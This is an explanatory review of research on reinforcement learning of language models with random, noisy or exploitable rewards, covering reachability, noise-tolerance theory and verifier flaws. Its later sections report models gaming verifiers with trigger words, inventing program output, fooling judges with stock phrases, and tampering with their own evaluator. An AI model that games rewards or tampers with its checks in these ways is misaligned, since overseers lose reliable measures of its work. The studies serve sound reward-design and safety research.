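Two other models followed the same order in the tests run. A late mid-training checkpoint of OLMo 3 rose from 30.0% to an average of 47.7% with random rewards, while SmolLM2, a smaller model, never got past the receptive stage. The timing also depends on the task. With correct rewards, the OLMo2-7B checkpoint at 462 billion tokens rose from 3% to 97% on questions about invented facts given in the prompt, but no run from that checkpoint got above 8.5% on arithmetic.

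### Equal scores, unequal prospects

A checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning is a poor predictor of how much it will improve. OLMo2-7B solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems both after 462 billion tokens and after 839 billion. With correct rewards, the best run from the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5%, while the best from the later one reached 55.0%. The averages over four runs were 5.3% and 31.1%.

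Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far, and how readily, a model can improve from its current state under stated limits:

$$\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A\in\mathfrak A}\;\mathbb E_U\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

Here θ<sub>0</sub> is the starting model, 𝔄 is the set of training methods the experimenter allows, B is the training budget, and J is the score on the task. U is the randomness in a run, such as the coin tosses and the sampled rollouts. Reachability is the highest average score that any allowed method can achieve from θ<sub>0</sub> within the budget. Testing one method gives a lower bound, so if coin tosses raise the average score by 5 points, the reachable score without correct feedback is at least 5 points above the current one.

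Some of the difference between the two 3.5% checkpoints might have been visible without any training. Their scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token, but reinforcement learning learns from random samples. If a checkpoint samples the right answer 0.5% of the time, about 2% of groups of four rollouts contain a correct one. At 5%, about 19% of groups do, so the model has far more to learn from, even if its greedy score is no higher. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they matched only the greedy scores.

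The scores also depend on where a model stops writing. Some checkpoints answer the question and then generate another one, and the scoring program may take the number it scores from the generated question. When the researchers ignored everything from the next "Question:" onwards, the checkpoint from the end of pre-training scored 41.5% instead of 2.5%. Much of its 79.5-point gain from correct rewards could therefore have come from learning to stop after answering.

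### Training two models on the same rollouts

On Chen and colleagues' account, stronger models do better with random rewards because they produce fewer wrong rollouts for a coin toss to reward. To see whether the rollouts are the whole story, Mao and colleagues gave two checkpoints identical ones. They used the last checkpoint of pre-training and the one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each wrote four responses to each of 500 problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, with the same coin tosses, and repeated this 16 times:

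| Source of the rollouts | Model trained | Starting score | Mean gain | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The best runs show large gains, but the mean gains are modest. Only one of the six planned statistical tests was significant after correction for multiple tests. With the pre-training rollouts, the mid-training checkpoint's score moved further, whether up or down, but the tests did not establish that it improved more often or by more. So the learner affects how much scores change under random rewards, but the evidence that it affects the direction of the change is weaker.

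Under the stricter scoring that ignores invented questions, the pre-training checkpoint falls from 41.5% to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the rollouts. The mid-training checkpoint rises from 14.5% to 38.4% or 39.3%. The model that started out more accurate got worse on this measure, which counts against any theory that stronger models benefit more. However, Mao and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues' analysis concerns models training on their own fresh rollouts.

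The experiment also bears on the dispute over clipping, because its updates used no clipping at all. When the mid-training checkpoint trained on its own stored rollouts, 13 of the 16 runs ended above the starting score. An average gain is possible even though the average update is zero, because the score need not respond equally to opposite updates. For a smooth measure of behaviour f, Mao and colleagues give the approximation

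$$\mathbb E\big[f(\theta+\eta\hat g)-f(\theta)\big]\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,C(\theta)\big)$$

where η is the step size, ĝ is the random update, C describes how widely the updates spread in each direction, and ∇²f is the curvature of f. Suppose two opposite updates are equally likely, and one raises accuracy by 20 points while the other lowers it by 10. The average update is zero, but the average score rises by 5 points.

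The sign depends on the curvature, so the formula doesn't predict a gain in general, but a low starting score makes a gain more likely. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so if its score just varies widely, the average will tend to rise.

### What the prompts contribute

Next, Mao and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the prompts. They trained the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5%, with random rewards on five kinds of prompt. Four of them kept an instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The fifth consisted entirely of random tokens. All the tests used real arithmetic problems with the instruction:

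| Training prompt | Runs | Mean final score | Best run | Runs ending at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 15 |
| The same problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 1 |
| Random tokens after the math instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 |

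A model can evidently reach 68.5% on arithmetic after training on gibberish with coin-toss rewards, as long as the gibberish follows a math instruction. But the average run with that instruction ended 3 points below the starting score, and training on real problems gave the lowest average of all. The statistics support only the claim that the instruction makes large changes in score more likely, whether up or down. Half of the runs with the instruction changed by more than ten points, compared with none of the runs without it. Four runs with the instruction gained more than ten points, which is too few to show that the instruction makes improvement more likely.

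The researchers suggest that the instruction brings out useful behaviour for the random updates to reinforce. A simpler possibility is that the test prompts contained the same instruction. Updates on that instruction will change how the model responds to it, for better or worse, while updates on gibberish mostly change how it responds to gibberish. The trained parameters moved by similar amounts in both conditions, which fits this explanation.

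Clay and colleagues varied the breadth of the training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards (any number between 0 and 1) on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Training on the mathematics problems raised its benchmark scores, as in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Training on the chat prompts barely improved its MATH score and lowered its AMC score.

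The comparison was repeated on a supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3. With 10,000 mixed prompts covering mathematics, code and instruction-following, the model's policy entropy jumped after about 400 steps and its scores collapsed on every test. With 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly and the damage was mostly limited to mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 86% to about 32%, while scores fell from about 65% to 62% on a general-knowledge test and from about 79% to 77% on an instruction-following test.

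Clay and colleagues conclude that narrow prompts focus a model on what it already tends to do, which helps if those tendencies are good. They conclude that with broad prompts, any response to anything is rewarded, so the model gradually loses what it had learned. But their narrow and broad sets also differ in size, so the model saw each narrow prompt about a hundred times as often in the same number of steps. For Qwen, the sets also differ in topic. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems and on 100 mixed prompts would help separate these causes.

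Their explanation also fits Qwen better than OLMo 3. A model that gets 86% of GSM8K right must have good tendencies in mathematics, yet it lost more than half of its accuracy. The 100 training problems may have been much harder than GSM8K, which would make its tendencies on them worse. Or the result may depend on how much room a model has to improve. The OLMo 3 checkpoint that started at 30% improved with random rewards, while this version started at 86% and had more room to fall than to rise.

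### Does picking the best run give the answers away?

Coin-toss rewards carry no information about correctness. Mao and colleagues prove that replacing the answer key with any other key would not change the probability of any course of training, provided nobody used the key to choose the problems, adjust the training or decide when to stop. Picking the best of 16 or 32 runs does use information about correctness, because someone has to score them all with the real key.

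Choosing one of N finished runs reintroduces information about correctness. The researchers show that this choice conveys at most log<sub>2</sub>N bits about the answer key, which is 4 bits for 16 runs and 5 for 32. They point out that even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one.

Suppose random rewards leave the average score unchanged but spread the final scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16 points. The best of 16 runs will on average score about 28 points above the starting model, and the best of 32 about 33 points above. The expected best score keeps rising with more runs. The best model does solve the problems, but the person who picked it by its score supplied the correct feedback that was missing from the random rewards. Repeatedly starting new random runs from the best model would be a slow way of training on correct answers.

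Mao and colleagues handle this fairly well in their definitions, which use the average over runs. They also list every final score and say that a maximum shows only what at least one run attained. But their figures and headline results rely much more on maxima. The checkpoint comparison sets the best of eight runs with random feedback against the best of only four with correct feedback.

They also chose the learning rate after 1,224 exploratory runs, all of which used mid-training checkpoints and were scored with the answer key. If the best settings for random rewards differ earlier in training, this choice could make the receptive stage look less responsive than it is.

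### Weak rewards on Qwen and Llama

Developers are more likely to have a poor reward than a random one. They may have only a few labelled problems, an unreliable answer key, or no key at all. Rahman and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models under all three conditions, on mathematics, science and puzzles involving grids and graphs.

They found that the most useful warning sign was how quickly the training reward stopped rising. They define saturation as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its eventual maximum:

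$$t_{\text{sat}}=\min\{t:\bar r_t\ge 0.99\,\bar r_{\max}\}$$

With only eight training problems, the reward saturated after this many steps:

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2.5 | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 302 | 170 | 55 |
| Science | 268 | 161 | 61 |
| Puzzles (larger versions of the models) | 150 | – | 29 |

When each model was trained on eight mathematics problems, Llama's reward saturated more than five times as fast as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's. By the time their rewards saturated, Llama had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 and Qwen had gained 29.7. Qwen did about as well in mathematics with eight problems as with 2,048, while Llama needed at least 512 to improve meaningfully on new problems. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a model whose reward saturates quickly is memorizing answers, while one whose reward keeps climbing is learning methods it can use elsewhere.

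The pattern is clearest in mathematics. Qwen's saturation after 150 steps on the puzzles is classed as fast, but its saturation after 161 steps on science is classed as slow. On one of the two kinds of puzzle, Llama gained slightly more than Qwen before saturation. Even in mathematics, the size of Qwen's lead is uncertain, because the Qwen models were base models and some of their improvement may have come from learning to present answers properly, which the instruction-tuned Llama had less need to learn.

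The researchers corrupted the answer key by replacing a share of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong ones. In mathematics and science, Qwen still improved when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama's results got worse at 50%, as did Qwen's on the puzzles. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same no matter how many labels were wrong. It learned false answers about as easily as true ones, which is good evidence of memorization.

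When the models graded themselves, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains with majority voting, and rewarding self-certainty eventually made every model collapse. In one science run, a general-purpose Qwen model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then put 0 in the answer box. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Shafayat and colleagues also saw this kind of reward hacking. The Model Collapse Step from He and colleagues uses a similar difference between models to predict which will benefit most from an answer key.

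### Reasoning that supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues had a language model group the responses by method and found that Llama's responses to its training problems were more varied than Qwen's. This is evidence against the idea that Llama saturates early because it tries too few approaches.

They therefore looked at reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer. A response can be faithful but wrong, if a mistake in the working leads consistently to the wrong result, or right but unfaithful, if the correct number appears at the end without following from the working. A second language model classified the responses as supported, partly supported or unsupported. In mathematics, many more of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't justify them.

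Faithfulness did not separate the models as well on the science questions, where nearly all correct answers had supporting reasoning, or on the puzzles, where Llama and Qwen were about equal. The researchers got a consistent result only by combining their two measures, counting the different methods among the faithful responses. The combination is reasonable, since a model with several sound methods has more to build on, but they introduced it after each measure had failed on its own. The labels also come from only eight problems per checkpoint. Other language models mostly agreed with the judge on a small sample, with scores of 0.75 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

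### Making Llama learn like Qwen

If the starting model decides the outcome, changing it should change what reinforcement learning can do. Rahman and colleagues tested this on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. They gave one copy about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another as it was. They then fine-tuned each on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning followed by a solution or the solution alone. Finally, they trained all four versions, along with Meta's own Instruct version, under three kinds of weak supervision. Their training curves show these gains on new problems:

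| Preparation | Eight training problems | Majority vote | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instruct version | None | None | None |
| Solutions only | None | None | None |
| Full reasoning | Modest | Modest | None |
| Mathematical text, then solutions only | None | None | Modest |
| Mathematical text, then full reasoning | Largest | Largest | Largest |

After training on both the mathematical text and the full reasoning, the Llama model behaved much like Qwen. Its reward rose for longer, more of its answers had supporting reasoning, and it improved under all three conditions. This is the strongest evidence that Qwen's advantage comes from its training data, since Llama's architecture didn't prevent the same result. The 52 billion tokens of mathematical text weren't enough on their own, because the copy that was then trained only on solutions gained nothing in two of the three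 conditions.

The experiment doesn't establish that faithfulness caused the improvement. Fine-tuning on full reasoning also teaches a model to write longer answers, check its work and try again, and any of these could have helped. The fine-tuning also supplied a lot of correct feedback, because Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that reached the right answer. Reinforcement learning could then work with only eight problems or a mostly wrong answer key, but the model had already been trained on 43,500 checked solutions. A developer without reliable answers in some field would find such solutions as hard to provide as an accurate reward.

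### Measuring abilities a model doesn't show

Researchers often look for a model's hidden abilities by probing, which means training a small classifier to read the right answers from the model's internal signals. A successful probe is hard to interpret because the classifier trains on correct answers and may have learned the task from them, rather than detected an ability the model already had. Mao and colleagues propose random-reward training as an alternative because random rewards can't teach a model the answers.

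We learn much less when random rewards fail to improve a model. At the end of pre-training, OLMo2-7B gained only 4.3 points on average from random rewards, but it was already solving 41.5% of the problems if the scorer ignored the invented questions. Reading its output more carefully revealed far more than 500 steps of random-reward training did, and took almost no effort. The final SmolLM2 checkpoint never exceeded 7.5% with random rewards but reached 54% and 78% in its two runs with correct rewards, so the random-reward result was far below the limit of that model's potential.

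Even a clear gain doesn't show how much of the ability a model had before training. Mao and colleagues stress that their proof doesn't show that the complete ability was already there, since a model can still learn from the prompts and its own responses. The gain may also be narrower than it looks. In the OLMo2 comparison, 15 random-reward runs ended at 50% or higher. When the answer had to appear on the requested line, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 of them scored zero. Those 11 models had become better at producing the right number while ignoring an instruction in the prompt. The researchers suggest testing whether a trained model answers equivalent versions of a question consistently, and comparing pass@k before and after training.

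## How much error in a reward can training tolerate?

Most real verifiers are better than chance but still make errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes rule-based checkers that reject right answers and language-model judges that accept wrong ones. A short calculation predicts how much error training can tolerate. The prediction is fairly accurate for random errors but can be badly wrong for errors that a model can learn to cause.

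### Two error rates and one number

Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f. Rewards are 1 or 0, so a right answer earns t on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference is

$$J=\mathbb E[r\mid\text{right}]-\mathbb E[r\mid\text{wrong}]=t-f$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. In a large group of rollouts where a share c are right, the average reward is ct + (1−c)f, or f + cJ. Subtracting this average leaves

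$$\text{right: } t-(f+cJ)=(1-c)J,\qquad \text{wrong: } f-(f+cJ)=-cJ$$

Both values are J times what a perfect verifier would give. Errors therefore weaken the push towards right answers, but they don't reverse it unless J is negative. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a quarter of the rollouts are right, the average advantages are:

| Verifier | t | f | J | Right answers | Wrong answers |
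|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Fairly good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +1.31 | −0.44 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Favours wrong answers | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.45 | +0.15 |

The fairly good verifier keeps about three-quarters of the push. On a problem the model solves only 5% of the time, about two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers because there are so many of them. The model should still improve, because each right answer is nine times as likely to earn a reward as each wrong one.

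A coin-toss reward doesn't push the model toward right or wrong answers. Neither does a verifier that accepts 90% of answers, right or wrong, or one that rejects everything. On the problem with a 5% solve rate, the verifier that rejects everything is correct 95% of the time, so a verifier's overall accuracy can be a very poor guide to its value as a reward. In the last row, training makes wrong answers more common, and more computation increases them further.

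### From one update to a whole run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this calculation to a full training run. If p is the model's probability of answering a problem wrongly, their simplest version says that p changes over training time s at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{ds}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether errors die out or take over. They conclude that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its "fate", and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

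They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, flipping the verdicts of the unit tests at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems:

| t | f | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
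| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results fall in the order the theory predicts, with the turning point at a J of zero. However, the noisy runs ended well below the clean one, and nobody knows whether they would have caught up, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge. The score in the last row also changed more than the theory predicts. A J of −0.1 should push the model much less than a J of 0.3 does, but it moved the score about four times as far. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer responses that ran past the length limit and automatically got zero, which would have lowered J further.

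In the two rows with a J of 0.3, wrongly accepting answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting them. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, but the result they cite suggests the opposite. According to that result, errors disappear faster late in training when the verifier never rejects a right answer, yet that verifier had the lower score.

This is probably because these runs never reached the late stage. For a problem the model solves 13% of the time, GRPO's formula with groups of eight gives right answers an average advantage 0.75 higher than wrong ones if the verifier's only errors are rejecting right answers, and 0.60 higher if its only errors are accepting wrong ones. Most rollouts are wrong at this stage, so a lenient verifier rewards many wrong answers. When the model is right 87% of the time, the two figures swap. On this calculation, random leniency does more harm on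 hard problems, and random strictness does more on easy ones.

### Why a strong prior can override J

The whole analysis assumes that every right answer has the same chance t of being accepted and every wrong answer has the same chance f, whatever its wording or method. It also assumes that t and f stay fixed as the model changes.

It also sorts responses only into right and wrong, but an update changes how the model formats its work, how long it writes and which method it uses, as well as its final answer. If a model has one good method and one bad one, rewarding a wrong answer that came from the good method can still make the model more accurate on other problems.

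Shao and colleagues' incorrect labels are an extreme case. A right answer never matched the label and a wrong one sometimes did, so t was zero and J was negative. The theory predicts collapse, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.1 points on MATH-500 when trained on these labels. Shao and colleagues also tested coin-toss rewards, for which J was exactly zero. In theory, such a reward gives training no direction, so the outcome depends on smaller effects that Rad and colleagues' equation omits, including clipping.

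*Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested how tolerance for reward error depends on the match between model and task. Models tolerated spurious rewards on tasks they were already well suited to, and both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B improved on some tasks even with random rewards. Spurious rewards consistently failed where the match was weak, as with Llama on mathematics and both models on hard logic puzzles. The paper concludes that contamination alone can't explain the tolerance, since Llama also showed it on tasks that suited it.

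### Flipping rewards on purpose

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that training can tolerate a large share of reversed rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with Proximal Policy Optimization. They reversed every reward on a random share of the questions, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. With 40% of questions reversed, J averages only 0.2, but the model's best score on MATH-500 was 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for accurate rewards. Training failed when 50% were reversed, which makes J zero.

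The untrained model's score of only about 5% makes the result look more impressive than it is. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model with a different prompt, so a large part of the gain probably came from learning to present answers properly. Noise reduced the gain by about 5% when measured from the lower starting score and by about 11% when measured from the higher one. Both trained scores are peaks, so they don't show any later decline.

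Lv and colleagues think noise does so little harm because wrong answers often contain sound reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and gave the model a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 phrases, such as "First, I need to", that it used. The score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, which they take as direct evidence that reinforcement learning activates abilities from pretraining. But they had collected the phrases from a model trained without any reversed rewards, so the choice of phrases depended partly on an accurate reward. The gain also didn't last, because the model began to revisit finished solutions repeatedly until it ran out of room to give an answer.

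Training tolerated less reward error on open-ended questions, where a learned reward model gave the scores. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses on 200 questions. Training with an 85% accurate reward model gave a net advantage of only 4 points over training with a 75% accurate one, but 25 points over training with a 65% accurate one. Adding the phrase reward to the 65% accurate model's low scores reduced the 25-point gap to 8 points.

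### Why other experiments found more damage

Several 2026 studies dispute this tolerance, including one by Zhu and Kang whose title calls noisy data "destructive". Gupta and Joshi compare the studies and conclude that most of the conflict comes from differences in noise and training setup.

Zhu and Kang replaced correct labels with wrong answers that the model itself tends to give. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. This kind of error is worse than Lv and colleagues' reversals because it always rewards the same wrong answer, while a reversal spreads the reward over every wrong answer. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on mostly wrong labels of this kind, their Qwen models kept improving but their Llama models didn't, so the base model matters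 here as well.

Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of one set of supposedly wrong labels were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the software had failed to match equivalent answers. An experiment that doesn't check for this will overstate how much noise its labels contain and how much its model can tolerate.

It also matters whether the flips affect whole groups or single rollouts. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they thought that separate flips would only slow learning. But Plesner and colleagues found that individual flips did more harm in programming tasks. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2.

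A likely reason is GRPO's silent groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. If all eight rollouts in a group fail and their verdicts all flip together, all eight get a reward of 1 and the model still learns nothing. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of flipping, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer is rewarded. If exactly one is, it gets an advantage of +2.65. Lv and colleagues used a different algorithm without such groups.

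El Mansouri and colleagues report the largest losses, with random flips lowering scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. They trained with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that noise does lasting harm under such a penalty. Training settles where the effect of the reward balances that of the penalty. Noise weakens the reward's effect, so final accuracy is lower however long the run lasts. El Mansouri and colleagues had also removed clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

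Some noise can be corrected if the designer knows the error rates. Replacing each reward with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

makes the average exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the two possible rewards become 1.125 and −0.125. With t = 0.55 and f = 0.45 they become 5.5 and −4.5, so the correction gets very noisy as J approaches zero. GRPO's own normalization would cancel it, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift or rescaling, so designers have to apply corrections after that step.

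Another correction needs only the rate at which the rule rejects correct answers. A small language model can estimate this rate by reviewing about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. It failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, even when given the true error rates.

### Errors a model can learn to cause

A random error gives the model nothing to learn, because repeating the same response won't reliably repeat the error. But if a verifier accepts any answer containing a certain word, the model can learn to write that word.

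Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could check these answers perfectly, so they knew exactly which errors they were adding. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, and with a perfect verifier both models went from about 20% to about 90% correct. With faulty verifiers, they found:

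| Fault in the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random flips at moderate rates | Slower, with a similar final score |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final score |
| Rejects right answers in English | Much slower at first, then improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower score |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower score |
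| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi give final scores of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect verifier.

Measuring J before training would not have predicted these results. Suppose 5% of wrong answers contain the keyword when training starts. The verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, so J is 0.95, near its maximum of 1. Once the model writes the keyword every time, the verifier accepts everything and J falls to zero. The English-rejecting verifier rejected nearly all right answers at first, so J started close to zero. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector, so both could then earn rewards for correct sums.

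The two keywords had different effects because each encouraged a different habit. With "Certainly", the model added a polite opening to otherwise ordinary working. With "python", it wrote a program it couldn't run and made up the output. The verifier gave full marks to any correct sum, and also to a wrong one if the response contained the keyword. The keyword is presumably much easier to learn because it works on every problem. Shao and colleagues had also rewarded the word "python", and doing so improved Qwen2.5-Math, which was good at predicting what its programs would print. Whether a flaw in the reward helps a model or ruins it can therefore depend on the model.

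Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the rollouts that contain the trigger:

$$C=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}A_i^*$$

S is the set of rollouts containing the trigger, A* is the advantage each rollout would get from a perfect verifier, and C is the mean of A* over S. In a group of eight rollouts with two right answers, each right answer has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, C is +0.96. If it appears only in wrong answers, C is −0.58.

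They repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers. Common triggers with a negative C led to collapse, while those with a positive C usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a positive C could spread along with the correct behaviour, and rare ones with a negative C tended to disappear. C helps explain these outcomes, but a designer can compute it only for a trigger they already suspect, and only with an accurate verifier to supply the true advantages.

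Reducing a verifier's error rate can make training results worse. When the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, training stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only above the right one or only below it. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle of the range, while errors on one side teach the model to overestimate or underestimate.

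They also tried replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier once every ten steps prevented most of the stalling. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, which removes much of the resource saving from using the faulty one. In most cases the model still learned the trigger but combined it with correct working.

### Leaky tests and gullible judges

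The errors in these experiments were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors that come with a real set of tests. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs always pass them. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks, rewarding half with the original tests and half with the additional ones. There were five pairs of 400-step runs, and Zhang fixed the main analysis and the criteria for success before collecting the results.

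The models trained on the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training but scored 0.2 points lower than the others on 292 new tasks. The statistical upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen in advance as the largest difference that would count as harmless.

This is good evidence that leaky tests did little damage here, but both groups gained only about two points on the new tasks. A loss of 1.5 points would have removed most of the benefit of training, and a loss within the 0.75-point limit could still have removed about a third of it.

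Zhang also examined all 2,821 cases in which the original tests rewarded a program that failed the additional ones. About 48% of these programs were wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the additional ones, so all the positive advantage went to such programs.

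Even so, the share of such programs did not grow during training, even in a longer run of 800 steps. The untrained models already produced mostly the same wrong outputs. The results probably differ from those of the keyword experiments because a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless on the next, so there is no general trick to learn. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, gave similar results. The tasks were short and the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that scale.

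A check that takes little compute can predict, before training, where most undeserved rewards will appear. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts correlated strongly (0.80) with where undeserved rewards later appeared. On the tasks the check flagged, 46% of rewards were undeserved, compared with 2% on the other tasks.

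Language-model judges are more dangerous because one trick can work on every question. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the model's outputs became a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted as an answer. With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Researchers then trained that judge to reject the phrases it had wrongly accepted. This prevented the collapses, but a new search found other phrases that worked between 9% and 31% of the time.

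Models can do still more damage when they have access to the verifier. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cover, a model that could alter its own evaluator eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Its first efforts to tamper had failed and it had gone back to honest solutions for a while, so a run that looks safe at first may not stay safe. The model tampered most readily when honest rewards were scarce, as is likely on the hardest tasks.

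### Costs that accuracy scores miss

A bad reward can harm a model even when the model does well on the task it was trained for. The most direct evidence is damage to other skills. Gupta and Joshi report that training Llama-3.2-3B on uncorrected noisy rewards reduced its score on the ARC-Challenge science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, models trained on wrong labels had a lower pass@k than the base model for every k above 1, meaning they solved fewer problems when given several attempts. Single-attempt mathematics scores alone would not reveal either loss.

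Reward hacking can also pass from one model to another, because developers often train a new model on an older one's solutions. In one experiment, only 1.2% of those solutions contained reward hacking, but two of the six models trained on them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the hacked solutions from the data prevented this, but finding them requires a better verifier than the one the older model exploited.

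A high evaluation score is not reassuring if the evaluation has the same weakness as the training reward. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained against a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The models' outputs also misled the stronger judge that the researchers used as the standard, and they reached a win rate of nearly 90% on a public creative-writing benchmark.

The most worrying side effect is a change in how a model behaves outside the training task. Zhang cites a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence that a model that learns to hack can become misaligned more broadly, acting against its developers' intentions in other situations. Zhang also cites an experiment in which retraining with an accurate reward cut the rate of hacking to 3%, but measurements inside the model suggested that it still had the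 ability to hack.

This probably doesn't apply to every verifier error. The wrong programs in Zhang's study look like honest attempts, and Zhang points out that they lack the cheating that seems to cause the wider misalignment. Even at the same error rate, a checker that occasionally accepts a wrong number may only slow training, while one that a model can deceive may teach the model that deception is rewarded.

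### What noise tolerance says about reward design

These results are reasonable evidence for the view that rewards mainly bring out existing abilities. If a model needed the reward to teach it mathematics, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions should have done more harm. Gupta and Joshi say Llama collapsed with only 30% reversed, which also fits the idea that the outcome depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand.

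But Lv and colleagues' training failed at 50%, where the rewards no longer carried any information about correctness. Their model could learn from a surprisingly weak signal, but the rewards had to be right more often than wrong. Only the coin-toss experiments test whether training can work without any signal, which is a different question from whether it can tolerate a weak one. Random errors also make training take more computation, even when the final score recovers. If halving J doubles the number of steps, a developer who saves money on a less accurate verifier will spend more on computation, and in a large training run the better verifier could easily be cheaper overall.

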